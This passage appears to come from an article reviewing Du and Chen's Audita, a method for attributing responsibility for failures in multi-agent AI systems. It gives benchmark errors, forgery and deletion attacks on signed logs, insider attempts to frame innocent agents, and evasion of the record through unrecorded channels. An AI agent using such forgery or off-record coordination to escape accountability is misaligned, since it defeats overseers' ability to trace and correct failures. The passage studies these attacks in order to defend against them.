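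A solver and the aggregator were joint causes of 56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41 failures in the three sets. A label that names only the solver leaves out the aggregator, which would have prevented the failure by following its rule. Du and Chen see signs of the same problem in Who&When. In 58.7% of its runs, a supervising agent, such as a verifier or orchestrator, stayed silent through the decisive error and was not labeled the culprit.

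The second set of tests, CulpaBench, simulates accidents in a factory with several robots. Its scenarios include two commands that are each enough to cause an accident, a command that a locked machine never carried out, a command overtaken by another, a stop order that nobody sent, and an error passed down a chain. The table gives the responsibility error, which measures how far the reported degrees of responsibility are from the true ones. If two agents each have a true degree of ½ and a method gives both 0, its error is 1.

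| Method | Maths problems | Two sufficient commands | Locked machine | Overtaken command | Missing stop order | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.159 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Model judge, whole log at once | 0.589 | 0.500 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Replay with one step changed | 0.408 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
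| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.095 | 0.667 | 0 |

Audita did not have the correct answers to the maths problems. A version that had them scored slightly worse, at 0.170, because it counted some honest errors as breaches.

Du and Chen also simulated 300 accidents that no agent had caused. Audita blamed no agent in any of them. The model judge named an agent every time, with all three Who&When formats, even though its instructions allowed the answer "NONE".

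Judges also had trouble with omissions. In 74 further accidents, a machine struck a worker during maintenance because an agent had not sent the required stop order. Judges blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs unless the list of candidates included the agent that had failed to send the order. Audita blamed the agent that should have sent it.

### Attacks on the record and on the innocent

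To test the value of signatures, Du and Chen inserted the same forged messages into a signed record and an unsigned copy. The forgeries framed an innocent agent in all 450 trials on the unsigned copy and had no effect on the signed record, where none passed verification. In another 450 trials, they deleted messages from the signed record. Audita flagged every deletion, and the range it gave for the degree of responsibility always contained the true value.

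They then staged 600 attacks by insiders with valid keys, using the two methods already described. In all 600, a rule-following agent became a genuine cause of the harm, with a degree of responsibility of 1. Audita never found that agent culpable and always produced a certificate naming the attacker. In 330 attempts to make the certificate blame a harmless bystander instead, it always named only the attacker as culpable.

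Du and Chen derived these attacks from their theorems, so the results confirm that the software behaves as proved. They do not show how Audita would fare against attackers who look for weaknesses outside the model, for example by communicating through unrecorded channels. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination to such channels, the verdict omitted an average of 0.157 of the responsibility. Audita missed some guilty agents, but in 1,200 trials it never shifted their responsibility to anyone else.

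### How much of the advantage comes from the scoring?

The most serious objection is that Du and Chen measure errors against true degrees of responsibility that follow Audita's own rule, under which an agent is responsible only if it was a cause and also breached a duty. Shapley values ignore duties, so any share they give to a blameless agent counts as an error. When Du and Chen removed the duties from Audita, its error on the maths problems rose to 0.408, the same as for replaying with one step changed and well above the error for Shapley values. Audita's lead over Shapley values on those problems therefore comes from using the same notion of duty as the scoring.

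The comparison is still useful to someone who thinks only rule-breakers should be culpable, because Audita applies that standard accurately. A program that shares no code with Audita's grading calculated the true degrees in the simulated accidents, so the zeros in the table are good evidence that Audita computes its own definition correctly. They are not evidence that the definition is right, and Du and Chen's own test of alternative duties showed that changing the standard changes the verdict in most cases.

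Audita's lead over Shapley values is also modest and depends on the model. The gap between them was 0.064, while the standard deviation across the three sets of maths problems was 0.030 for Audita and 0.042 for Shapley values. With the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

The tests simulate accidents, using scenarios drawn from 42 public records of robot accidents. In 11 of the records someone failed to apply a safeguard, and in 7 a machine started unexpectedly during maintenance. None had two causes that were each sufficient to cause the accident, a pattern Du and Chen took from legal and philosophical writing. Single-step replay fails completely in that scenario, which may be rare in factories. It could be more common among AI agents, since developers often run several copies of a model on the same task.

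### Long runs and old logs

Audita finds joint causes by searching combinations of messages, and each extra candidate message roughly doubles the search time. A search took 0.92 seconds with 8 candidates, 15 seconds with 12 and 62 seconds with 14. At that rate, 20 candidates would take more than an hour and 30 would take about seven weeks. The production gate reduces the number of candidates, but an exact search may be impractical in a long pipeline where most messages contribute to the result. Storage is less of a problem, at 393 bytes for each signed message.

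The method also needs a system that developers have prepared in advance. The runs in Who&When are unsigned logs, and nobody can rerun them, so Du and Chen could test only a reduced version on them, based on the log and the agents' roles and duties. It named the right agent in 40.8% of runs, while judges using the same model did so in 41.3% to 51.1%. It found the right step in 32.1% of runs, within the judges' range of 25.5% to 33.7%.

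### When nobody broke a rule

Audita can describe some cases of diffuse causation without assigning culpability. If the analyst rounds 14.45% to 14.5% and the writer rounds that to 15%, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, because the note would not have said 15% if either had not rounded. If their instructions allowed rounding, neither is culpable. The operator can prevent a repeat by letting only the writer round figures, but that new duty cannot apply to the note already published. Audita does not cover harm that builds up gradually, without a moment at which the outcome becomes bad.

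Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who answers for such failures, for example the owner of the whole system or whoever has authority to approve its output. In the revenue-note pipeline, the company that publishes the note could accept responsibility for any error that breaks no rule. An investor would then know whom to approach even if the investigation found no culprit.
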